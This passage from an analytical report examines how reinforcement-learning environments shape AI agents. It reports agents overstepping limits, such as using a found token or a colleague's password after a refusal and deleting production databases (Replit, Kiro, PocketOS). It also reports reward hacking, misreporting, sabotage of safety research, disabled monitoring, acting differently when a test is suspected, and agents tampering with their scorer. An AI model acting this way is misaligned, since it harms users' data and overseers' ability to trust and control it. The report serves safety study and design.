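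Concurrency controls are the better first step for data that agents reach only through software the developer manages, because a database can reject an outdated write regardless of how the model was trained. Training matters more where people and outside agents can make changes freely, and for decisions that the controls leave to the agent, such as what to do after a rejected write. No published experiment compares the two approaches on the same tasks. A good way to compare them would be to let agents in CooperBench see and repair the merged code, and to test them before and after multi-agent training.

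## Logins, permissions, rate limits and irreversible actions

A live system can stop an agent in many ways besides rejecting a write. To move Maria's call in a real company, the agent first has to sign in, perhaps with a code sent to the employee's phone. Its login may expire before the task is done. It may have permission to read every calendar but change only one, and a long search may exceed its quota. Some websites block automated visitors altogether.

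Sandboxes leave out much of this friction for practical reasons. Suppose a calendar service allows 60 requests a minute per account. A group of 64 rollouts with 30 requests each would need 32 minutes to make its 1,920 requests through one account, so a developer has good reason to switch the limit off. Other obstacles disappear by accident. If a login lasts an hour and each ten-minute rollout starts with a fresh one, the agent never has to deal with an expired login.

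### Faults and refusals

A fault is a system failing to do what its owner wants. A refusal is a system doing exactly what its owner wants, which in this case is to keep the agent out. Web services indicate the difference, roughly, with numbered status codes:

| Response | Usual meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| 503, service unavailable | A temporary fault | Wait and try again |
| 429, too many requests | The account has used up its quota | Wait as long as the service asks, and don't switch accounts |
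| 401, unauthorized | The login is missing or has expired | Renew it in the approved way, or ask the user to |
| 403, forbidden | This account may not do this | Stop and ask someone who can grant permission |
| A block page or a puzzle for humans | The owner doesn't want automated visitors | Use an official interface if there is one, otherwise tell the user |

Status codes can be ambiguous. Some services reply "not found" when a file exists but the account isn't allowed to see it, and a 403 can come from a mistake in the settings. Even then, the agent should leave the correction to someone with authority over the system rather than look for another way in.

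The way builders select training tasks tends to blur this distinction. Barber and Denain's interviews yielded a rule of thumb that a usable task needs at least one success. The rule sensibly removes broken tasks, but it also removes tasks in which an obstacle is supposed to stop the agent, unless the builder counts stopping as a success. Every remaining task has some way to get past the obstacles and finish the job.

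Suppose an agent gets a 403 and finds a colleague's password in a settings file. Two of 64 rollouts use the password and finish the task, and the other 62 fail or stop. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so rarer successes get larger advantages. Each of the two successes gets about +5.6, compared with +1.73 in the earlier example. The grader checks only whether the end state is correct, so training strongly reinforces using other people's passwords.

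A builder could counter this by adding tasks where the agent should stop and report the refusal, and giving full reward when it does. The builder would also need closely matched tasks where the obstacle is temporary or has an approved solution, or the agent may learn to give up at the first error. The grader would also have to check which credentials the agent used. Barber and Denain interviewed builders and didn't test the resulting models, so we don't know how much of this habit real agents pick up from solvable tasks.

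### Cloned and live websites

Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for an ordinary website clone, while an interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. The extra money buys functions that work properly, but the clone's maker doesn't share the original owner's reasons for keeping agents out, which can be strong. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

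The most useful measurement would be one agent's success rate on the same tasks in a clone and in the original. Barber and Denain don't report this comparison. Ren and colleagues compare simulated and real search tools, but their comparison isn't a substitute because searching needs no personal account.

An invented example shows how much access alone could matter. Say an agent completes 80% of its tasks on clones. One in five of the live sites blocks it, and one in ten of the others requires a sign-in code that it can't get. Even if the live sites are otherwise identical to the clones, its success rate falls to

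0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576

or about 58%, a gap of 22 points.

Training shouldn't try to close all of that gap. An agent that stops when a site blocks it is respecting the site owner's decision, but stopping lowers its success rate. An agent that disguised itself as a human visitor would have a smaller G(π) but behave worse.

### Why resetting hides the cost of destruction

Resetting a training environment restores any data the agent destroyed, so the agent loses reward for the destruction only if the grader detects it. A grader that compares the final data with the expected data would detect missing records, but it would still pass an agent that deleted everything and rebuilt the same records from a script. An agent can often rebuild sandbox data this way because a script generated it, but no such script exists for real customers' bookings.

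Suppose an agent can fix a fault by deleting a system and rebuilding it, which works 90% of the time, or by repairing it in place, which works 80% of the time. In the sandbox, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. If half of a large GRPO group tries each route, the average advantage is about +0.14 for deleting and −0.14 for repairing, so training favours deleting the system.

Now let q be the chance that the system is live, and let a live loss cost 100 times what a success is worth. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 − 100q on average and the repair is still worth 0.8. The repair is better when

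q > (0.9 − 0.8) / 100 = 0.001

The agent should choose the safe route unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the system is disposable. If a good backup reduces the harm from a loss from 100 to 2, the agent needs to be only 95% sure.

Checking first is often better than committing to either the shortcut or the repair. At q = 1%, the shortcut is worth −0.1 and the repair 0.8. With a reliable check that reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent can take the shortcut only on disposable systems, and its expected reward is about 0.89. In a sandbox where nothing is ever live, the same check lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.89, so training slightly discourages checking.

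A developer could mark some systems in training as live and subtract 100 from the reward if the agent destroys one. Marked systems would have to be much more common in training than live systems are in real use, because if only one task in 1,000 had one, about 94% of batches of 64 tasks would contain none. The marks should also vary, because an agent that has learned to avoid databases called "PROD" may still delete a live one with an ordinary name, or mistake a real system for part of a test.

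### Replit and Amazon's Kiro

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app for nine days with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent deleted a production database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did so during a code freeze, after eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that this "should never be possible".

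The two men don't seem to disagree about the main facts. Development and production shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so there was no safe copy for the agent to experiment on. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it himself. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned no results. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, because a model's explanation of its own actions can be plausible without being accurate, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups.

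The parties disagree more about an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers in Amazon's cloud unit let Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was down for 13 hours. The engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

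In its statement, Amazon confirms a disruption in one of its 39 regions to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than intended, and says that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It doesn't mention what Kiro chose to do.

Amazon also calls the Financial Times's claim that a second incident affected its cloud unit "entirely false". But it had told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second incident didn't affect a service that customers use. The dispute may therefore be about what counts as affecting the cloud unit.

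### Conflicting accounts of PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when its credentials didn't match. It looked for another login and found a token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but the agent used it to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume that held the production database, which took nine seconds.

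Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's version. He agrees about the token and the deletion but not about much of the rest:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full access, and nobody can narrow it | Narrower tokens existed, but the sign-up steps didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | Railway also keeps off-site copies, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
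| The data | The latest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered all of it |

Crane wrote before the recovery, which explains the last row. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his update of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Later claims that PocketOS lost data permanently contradict both parties. The loss still disrupted Crane's customers, who had people arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings.

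The agent lacked permission and then went looking for more, which fits the worry about solvable obstacles. It later wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A user's *Critical Bug Report* about Google's coding tool Antigravity describes Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly wiping a database while trying to fix a problem with an administrator's login. If these accounts are right, the pattern isn't limited to one company's models.

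### A live database in place of a test one

The July 2026 case involved no refusal. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post, which seems to be the only first-hand source. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to his website's live database and let it repair the structure on its own. The agent used the database tool Prisma to run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties before replaying the project's past changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

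It was a personal project, and the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, which dates the incident to 28 July, reports that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The case is useful because the command looks harmless, so an agent that had learned never to type "delete" could still have run it. Avoiding the loss required knowing what the tool does with the shadow database and checking which address the agent was passing.

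### Cyera's count of 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a study of how common such incidents are, done for the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, and in 188 of them an AI system did harm without any attacker. They count 65 cases of deleted data or code.

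Cyera sells products that protect company data and tied a later series, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), to the launch of a product that guards against agents. The count has other weaknesses. Its categories add up to 218 rather than 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data. Some of their cases, such as robotaxis stopping in traffic, have little to do with office or coding agents.

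Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. If sessions grew tenfold and incidents fivefold, the risk per session would have halved. They believe companies hide many incidents, so the true number is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

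### Access control and backups as the rival explanation

Amazon's defence of Kiro, which blames access permissions, can be extended to the other cases. Replit's agent couldn't have reached Lemkin's live data if development had used a separate database, and a token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS. Antipov, too, blames the July loss partly on the access the developer gave the agent. Systems also get deleted when no agent is involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, which had a backup with another company.

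The expected loss per session makes the disagreement clearer:

expected loss = a × g × L

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something destructive on a live system, g is the chance that permissions and approvals let it through, and L is the cost after any recovery. Training affects a, access control affects g, and backups affect L. Every recorded loss required all three to be above zero, so it may not make sense to single out one as the cause.

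Most of the announced fixes affect g and L. Replit separated its databases and keeps the agent in the development database by default. Amazon began requiring a second person's review for production access. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and Railway now allows the same for deletions by programs. The models may still have contributed to the losses, since the choice of fix partly reflects what each company controls. Railway, for example, hosts software and has no model to retrain. Tom's Hardware had heard nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the PocketOS loss.

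Backups can limit the damage when an agent deletes data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, law professor William Baude lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to update page numbers, but Dropbox still had copies. Not every backup covers every deletion. According to a reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, PocketOS lost a whole volume, for which Railway keeps a snapshot, and deleting data inside a running database is a very different situation.

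Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Japanese technology site @IT reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 testers. Only 13.6% of all testers stopped it, as did about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's own automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The command was meant to be easy to recognise, so one like the Prisma comparison would probably get past both users and the check more often.

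More incident reports won't distinguish between the two explanations, because every report describes both an agent that chose badly and a system that allowed it. A developer could test the explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in ordinary resettable environments and the other in environments where the system's refusals can't be bypassed and destroying anything live is penalised. Both copies would then work in identical test systems that contain a stray token and a badly labelled database. If the first copy attempted more destructive actions, training would be part of the cause. Equal rates would favour the rival explanation, or at least suggest that this kind of training doesn't help.

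The experiment would need many sessions because such attempts are rare. If the baseline rate is one in 1,000 sessions, detecting a doubling would take about 16,000 sessions per copy, by the rule of thumb from Cursor's A/B test. Running that many is feasible in sandboxes, where the attempts harm nobody.

Companies could also publish how often their controls block destructive commands from agents and from employees with the same permissions and similar work. Blocked attempts directly show how often each group tries to run such commands, whatever the state of the backups. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no rates.

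For now, access control and backups explain fairly well why these losses were possible and why some were much worse than others. They don't explain why an agent with a credentials problem would delete a storage volume. They are also the quicker fix, since a company can narrow a token's permissions in an afternoon and know exactly what the token no longer allows. But some jobs require a dangerous permission. An agent that writes to customers must be able to send email, and a backup can't undo sending a confidential message to the wrong person.

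## Habits that agents carry over from training environments

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database may have lacked a skill, such as checking which system a command would affect. Or it may have followed a habit that works well in a sandbox, such as getting past whatever blocks the task. An agent that lacks a skill needs more practice, but more practice in the same environment strengthens a bad habit, because the habit is part of why the agent scores well there.

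Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example from ordinary chat in *Chunky Post-Training*. When asked whether 5 + 8 is 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could evidently add, but something in the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user, which is useful when the user is wrong.

### How an unnoticed pattern becomes a habit

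Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray and colleagues argue that every collection also has incidental features, which the model learns to treat as cues for that behaviour. For example, if the prompts in a coding collection are unusually formal, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of plans for different kinds of weather by writing a Python program, apparently because the list kept repeating the word "if".

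Rewards can teach incidental patterns too. Suppose an agent ought to follow a principle z, but a simpler rule c leads to the same action in nearly every training task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the two lead to different actions in a share d of the tasks, then

J(z) − J(c) ≤ d

where J is the average reward for following each. "Fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" might call for different code in one training task out of 500. Fixing the bug then earns at most 0.002 more on average, and it earns less if the tests are wrong. In real projects with patchy tests, the two would differ far more often. The designers don't have to notice the simpler rule for the agent to learn it.

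Murray and colleagues traced several failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to patterns in its worked examples, and removed data to test whether those patterns were the cause. The habits had survived the reinforcement learning that followed. For closed models such as Haiku, they could show only that the failures exist. Their search program looks for prompts that cause trouble, so its results are weak evidence of how common the failures are in ordinary use. Because they studied single replies, their work is good evidence that patterns in training examples can become habits, but not that agents have any particular habit.

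### Five suspected habits

| Habit | Why training might reward it | Evidence that training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to satisfy tests | The grader runs the tests and ignores everything else | Traced to training in experiments |
| Suppressing errors | A program that hides an error may pass a test that a crash would fail | Conjecture |
| Never stopping to ask | The environment has no user, so a question wastes a step | Conjecture |
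| Assuming that a solution exists | Builders discard tasks that no attempt solves | Conjecture |
| Declaring success early | A grader that relies on the agent's report can't see what it leaves out | Conjecture |

The evidence for the first habit is strong. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so in nearly 100% of attempts by the end of training, after 24 steps. As a control, the researchers also trained models with the loopholes closed, and these didn't learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in its small test environment carried over to domains the model hadn't trained on.

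Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios in tests by the company Gray Swan. The habit is therefore avoidable, though the rates depend heavily on the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's tests but about 30% of the time in another benchmark, described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

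Agents sometimes suppress errors, as with the empty stand-ins in the Bun port, but this doesn't show where they learned to do it. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions doesn't show where that habit came from either. Composer's reward did lead to the opposite habit, asking questions to put off risky edits, so training can shape how often an agent asks.

Agents may learn to assume that a solution exists because of how training tasks are chosen. A rule of thumb in Barber and Denain's interviews is that a usable task needs at least one success, so an agent trained on such tasks rarely gets a reward for reporting that something can't be done. Comparing agents trained with and without impossible tasks would show whether this matters.

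The nearest evidence on agents declaring success too early is about incomplete reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed materially from those in its code. Neither source links the behaviour to a particular part of training.

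### Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's real training. They did not train or instruct the model to deceive people.

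The model learned to cheat on the exercises, and its behaviour also changed in unrelated situations. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, it pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misaligned behaviour.

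In another test, a group of hackers offered to free the model from its constraints if it built them a way into a company's system. In the session CyberScoop describes, the model declined, partly because it had concluded that it was in training and would lose reward for accepting. It might have acted differently if it had thought the offer was real.

Anthropic believes the model treated cheating as forbidden and so learned a broader willingness to do forbidden things. This suggested a remedy called the inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that cheating no longer involves disobedience. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the idea with supervised fine-tuning by adding explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.

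Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and tried further countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Anthropic | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Good behaviour in chat, continued misalignment in programming | — |
| Prompts that strictly forbid cheating | More misalignment | — |
| Prompts that permit cheating | Much less misalignment | About as little as in models that never cheated |
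| Closing the loopholes | — | Little misalignment |
| Earlier training on documents that present cheating as acceptable | — | More misalignment |

The last result surprised the researchers, because the documents had seemed to work. The model spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, where 1 is worst, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary cheating models. What a model says about a habit is therefore a poor guide to how the habit will affect its other behaviour.

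Anthropic uses inoculation prompts in its real training, but the evidence for them is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. The prompts also don't stop the cheating, and can even speed it up. Closing the loopholes is a more complete remedy, but only if developers find them all.

The experiment shows what can follow from cheating, but not how often ordinary training leads to it, because the researchers supplied the hints. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that its o3 model showed none of this broad misalignment on a subset of Anthropic's tests. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because o3 had rarely cheated successfully during the part of training that OpenAI examined.

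### Recognising a simulation

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. He said it tries tricks that it has learned will earn more reward in the fake environment. This is one of his reasons for making the environment resemble a user's computer as closely as possible. His observation is informed, but outsiders can't check it because he gives no rates or examples.

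OpenAI measured something similar in o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it suspected it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. More generally, the model reasoned increasingly about how something outside the task's scenario might grade or monitor it, and it sometimes searched its environment for the supposed grader. The increase also occurred where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. Thinking about the grader is therefore a sixth habit, and OpenAI has traced its growth to training more directly than anyone has for the four conjectured habits.

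System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now often cover this kind of suspicion. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the rate of voiced suspicion as "significantly higher than in prior models". The company also examines models' internal activity for suspicion they don't voice. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives one figure for unvoiced suspicion, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives several from the card for Mythos 5.2.

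| Model | Measure | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Voiced suspicion | About 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Voiced suspicion, same test as Opus 4.7 | About 1% each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unvoiced suspicion | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that suspicion affected a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that suspicion affected a choice | 43% |

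These measures differ too much to show a single trend. The rate also depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its environments hardly ever said they suspected a test, though it treats this as a lower bound because models may notice a test without mentioning it.

The Opus 4.7 figure is the most useful for people who build environments. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, another Claude model simulated the tools in that test, and inconsistencies in the simulated replies triggered most of the suspicion. Simulator errors like those EnvSimBench measured can therefore reveal to an agent that it is in a simulation, as well as teach it false rules.

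### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted without authorisation against the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, access to about 1,300 transcripts and six days at its offices. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some also took part to get answers to particular tasks.

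On this reading, the agents were pursuing a score, and the organisations' real systems were a means to it. One agent had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, and instead of reporting this, it looked for another way to get the score. That fits better with the idea that agents learn to seek reward than with the idea that they assume every task has a solution.

This interpretation relies on what the agents wrote while they worked, which can be incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. The investigation also didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the agents. OpenAI has said agents were already communicating without permission during training in May. Training may therefore have reinforced some of this behaviour,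 but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

Other developers' agents have also caused incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

### Realism compared with consistent behaviour

Developers could make simulations harder to recognise by using tools that keep their own state, which would remove the kind of inconsistency that Opus 4.7 detected. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran tasks from AISI staff's own use of Claude Code through the evaluation software to see how much of the suspicion comes from the test setup. According to the paper, some suspicion may be unavoidable because nobody yet gives agents the most dangerous tasks. For example, even a perfect copy of a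 power station's controls would look like a test to a model that has learned that it doesn't run power stations.

More realistic training environments could make cheating worse if the grader still fails to catch it. An agent that can recognise a sandbox may cheat only there. If the developer makes the sandbox look exactly like a customer's project but leaves the loopholes open, the agent may learn to cheat in real customers' projects too.

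The alternative is to teach agents to act the same whether or not a situation seems real. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its written principles. But cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card contains almost no information about how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a situation isn't real.

Studies conflict on whether a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on answers.

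Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, offer a possible explanation. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

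The agents sometimes suspected they were being tested in real work too. Exame gives figures, apparently from the same study, showing that agents voiced suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. A developer can't remove suspicion in real work by improving a simulation. It may be more useful to make the right action clear, so that the agent doesn't have to guess what a test would reward.

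In a quick experiment by peralice, adding one line to an environment designed to tempt models into cheating cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. This may be why the result seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

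A developer could train for consistency by running each task with and without signs of a test and penalising differences in behaviour. This covers only the signs the developer thinks of, much as domain randomization covers only the variations in the simulator. Penalising the suspicious thoughts is riskier because the model may learn to hide them, as OpenAI warns. In one of its tests, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of that reinforcement learning to 2.7% at o3's release. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

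An agent can also behave consistently and still cheat often. Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same with and without the added line, cheating more than half the time either way. A developer could trust that test result but would still have to fix the cheating.

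## What realism costs and what it buys

Removing the signs of a simulation and closing its loopholes take skilled work, which AI developers increasingly pay other companies to do. Whether a close copy is worth the money depends on its price, the cost of computing time to train in it, and how much more an agent learns there than in a crude copy. Only the price is reasonably well known.

### Who builds the environments

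Barber and Denain describe four kinds of builder:

- Specialist start-ups. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.
- Data-labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly data that people had labelled. Their advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly.
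- AI developers' own teams, which save the supplier's margin and keep training plans secret. Cursor's team can also draw on its users' sessions.
- Software companies that model their own products. Salesforce knows the odd cases in its software better than anyone copying it from outside.

Google is unusual in owning both a leading model and widely used office software. Kourabi and Patel report that it has also tightened its limits on automated access to products like Gmail, which makes those products harder for others to copy.

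They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They think it probably wants many suppliers so that environments become interchangeable and cheap. OpenAI seems to use fewer suppliers but spend more on data overall.

### Prices in early 2026

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product like Slack | About $300,000 |
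| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six to seven figures per quarter |

The $20,000 figure comes from Kourabi and Patel, who say OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies. The $300,000 figure is less certain because only one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned it. Several of them agreed on the range for tasks.

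A hundred simple copies therefore cost about $2 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so a large developer can afford many environments that turn out to be useless.

### Invented companies and bankrupt ones

The products have become more elaborate since then. WOWO, an Indiana radio station, summarises a report in The Atlantic about Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that Turing created. Its employees have salaries, performance reviews, disputes and private lives. Another simulation contains a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 documents. The staff of Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, so an agent might learn unhealthy norms from such a realistic office.

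Plato, a San Francisco start-up, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company checks how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself, so that agents aren't rewarded for breaking the rules. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

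Other builders buy the records of real companies. The training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*. It also offered $12.5 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, hoping to beat a bid from Google, according to Shao (2026) in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*. Smaller archives are much cheaper. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* relays a Forbes report that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals for defunct firms in a year, recovering just over $1 million for their founders. That is roughly $10,000 per deal, half the price of a simple website copy.

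An archive can't respond to new actions, though, so someone still has to build working software around it. The employees whose messages it contains probably didn't expect them to be sold, and privacy experts doubt that sellers always anonymise them properly.

The labelling firms are buying some of the specialists. Deeptune, which told Fortune (2026) that it builds "flight simulators" for AI at work, raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to sell itself to Mercor. Mercor said at the time that it had $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). By November it was valued at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

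These figures show strong demand, but they don't give a newer price for a task or an environment, or show that buyers are paying for fidelity. Halluminate, a nine-person company that sells financial environments, claims revenue of tens of millions of dollars a year and four of the top five closed-model US laboratories as customers. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the complexity of its environments has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging new models. That is a 2.8- to 4-fold increase each year. By complexity he means longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files, all of which a builder can add without making the environment any more like a real bank.

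Halluminate's own benchmark suggests that realistic material reveals weaknesses. Deal professionals wrote its 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity transactions. In one, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%, and agents often relied on information that a later message had replaced. The benchmark doesn't show whether training in such an environment would fix this, or whether a much cheaper environment would work as well.

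### Why cheap tasks might waste compute

The main economic argument for expensive tasks comes from Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate what a developer spends on computing for each task:

1. In their experience, an attempt at a demanding training task produced a transcript of about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Transcripts were growing fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens for the following year.
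2. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. At that price, one rollout costs $7.50.
3. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480.
4. Developers reuse tasks in several training runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

They argue that a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on the task itself risks wasting far more if the computing costs $2,400. They expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

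Adding the interview prices shows how much this matters. Let E be the price of an environment, N the number of tasks it supports, T the price of a task and C the computing cost per task. The full cost per task is

E/N + T + C

For an assumed 300 tasks per environment:

| Cost per task | Faithful copy, expensive tasks | Simple copy, cheap tasks |
|---|---|---|
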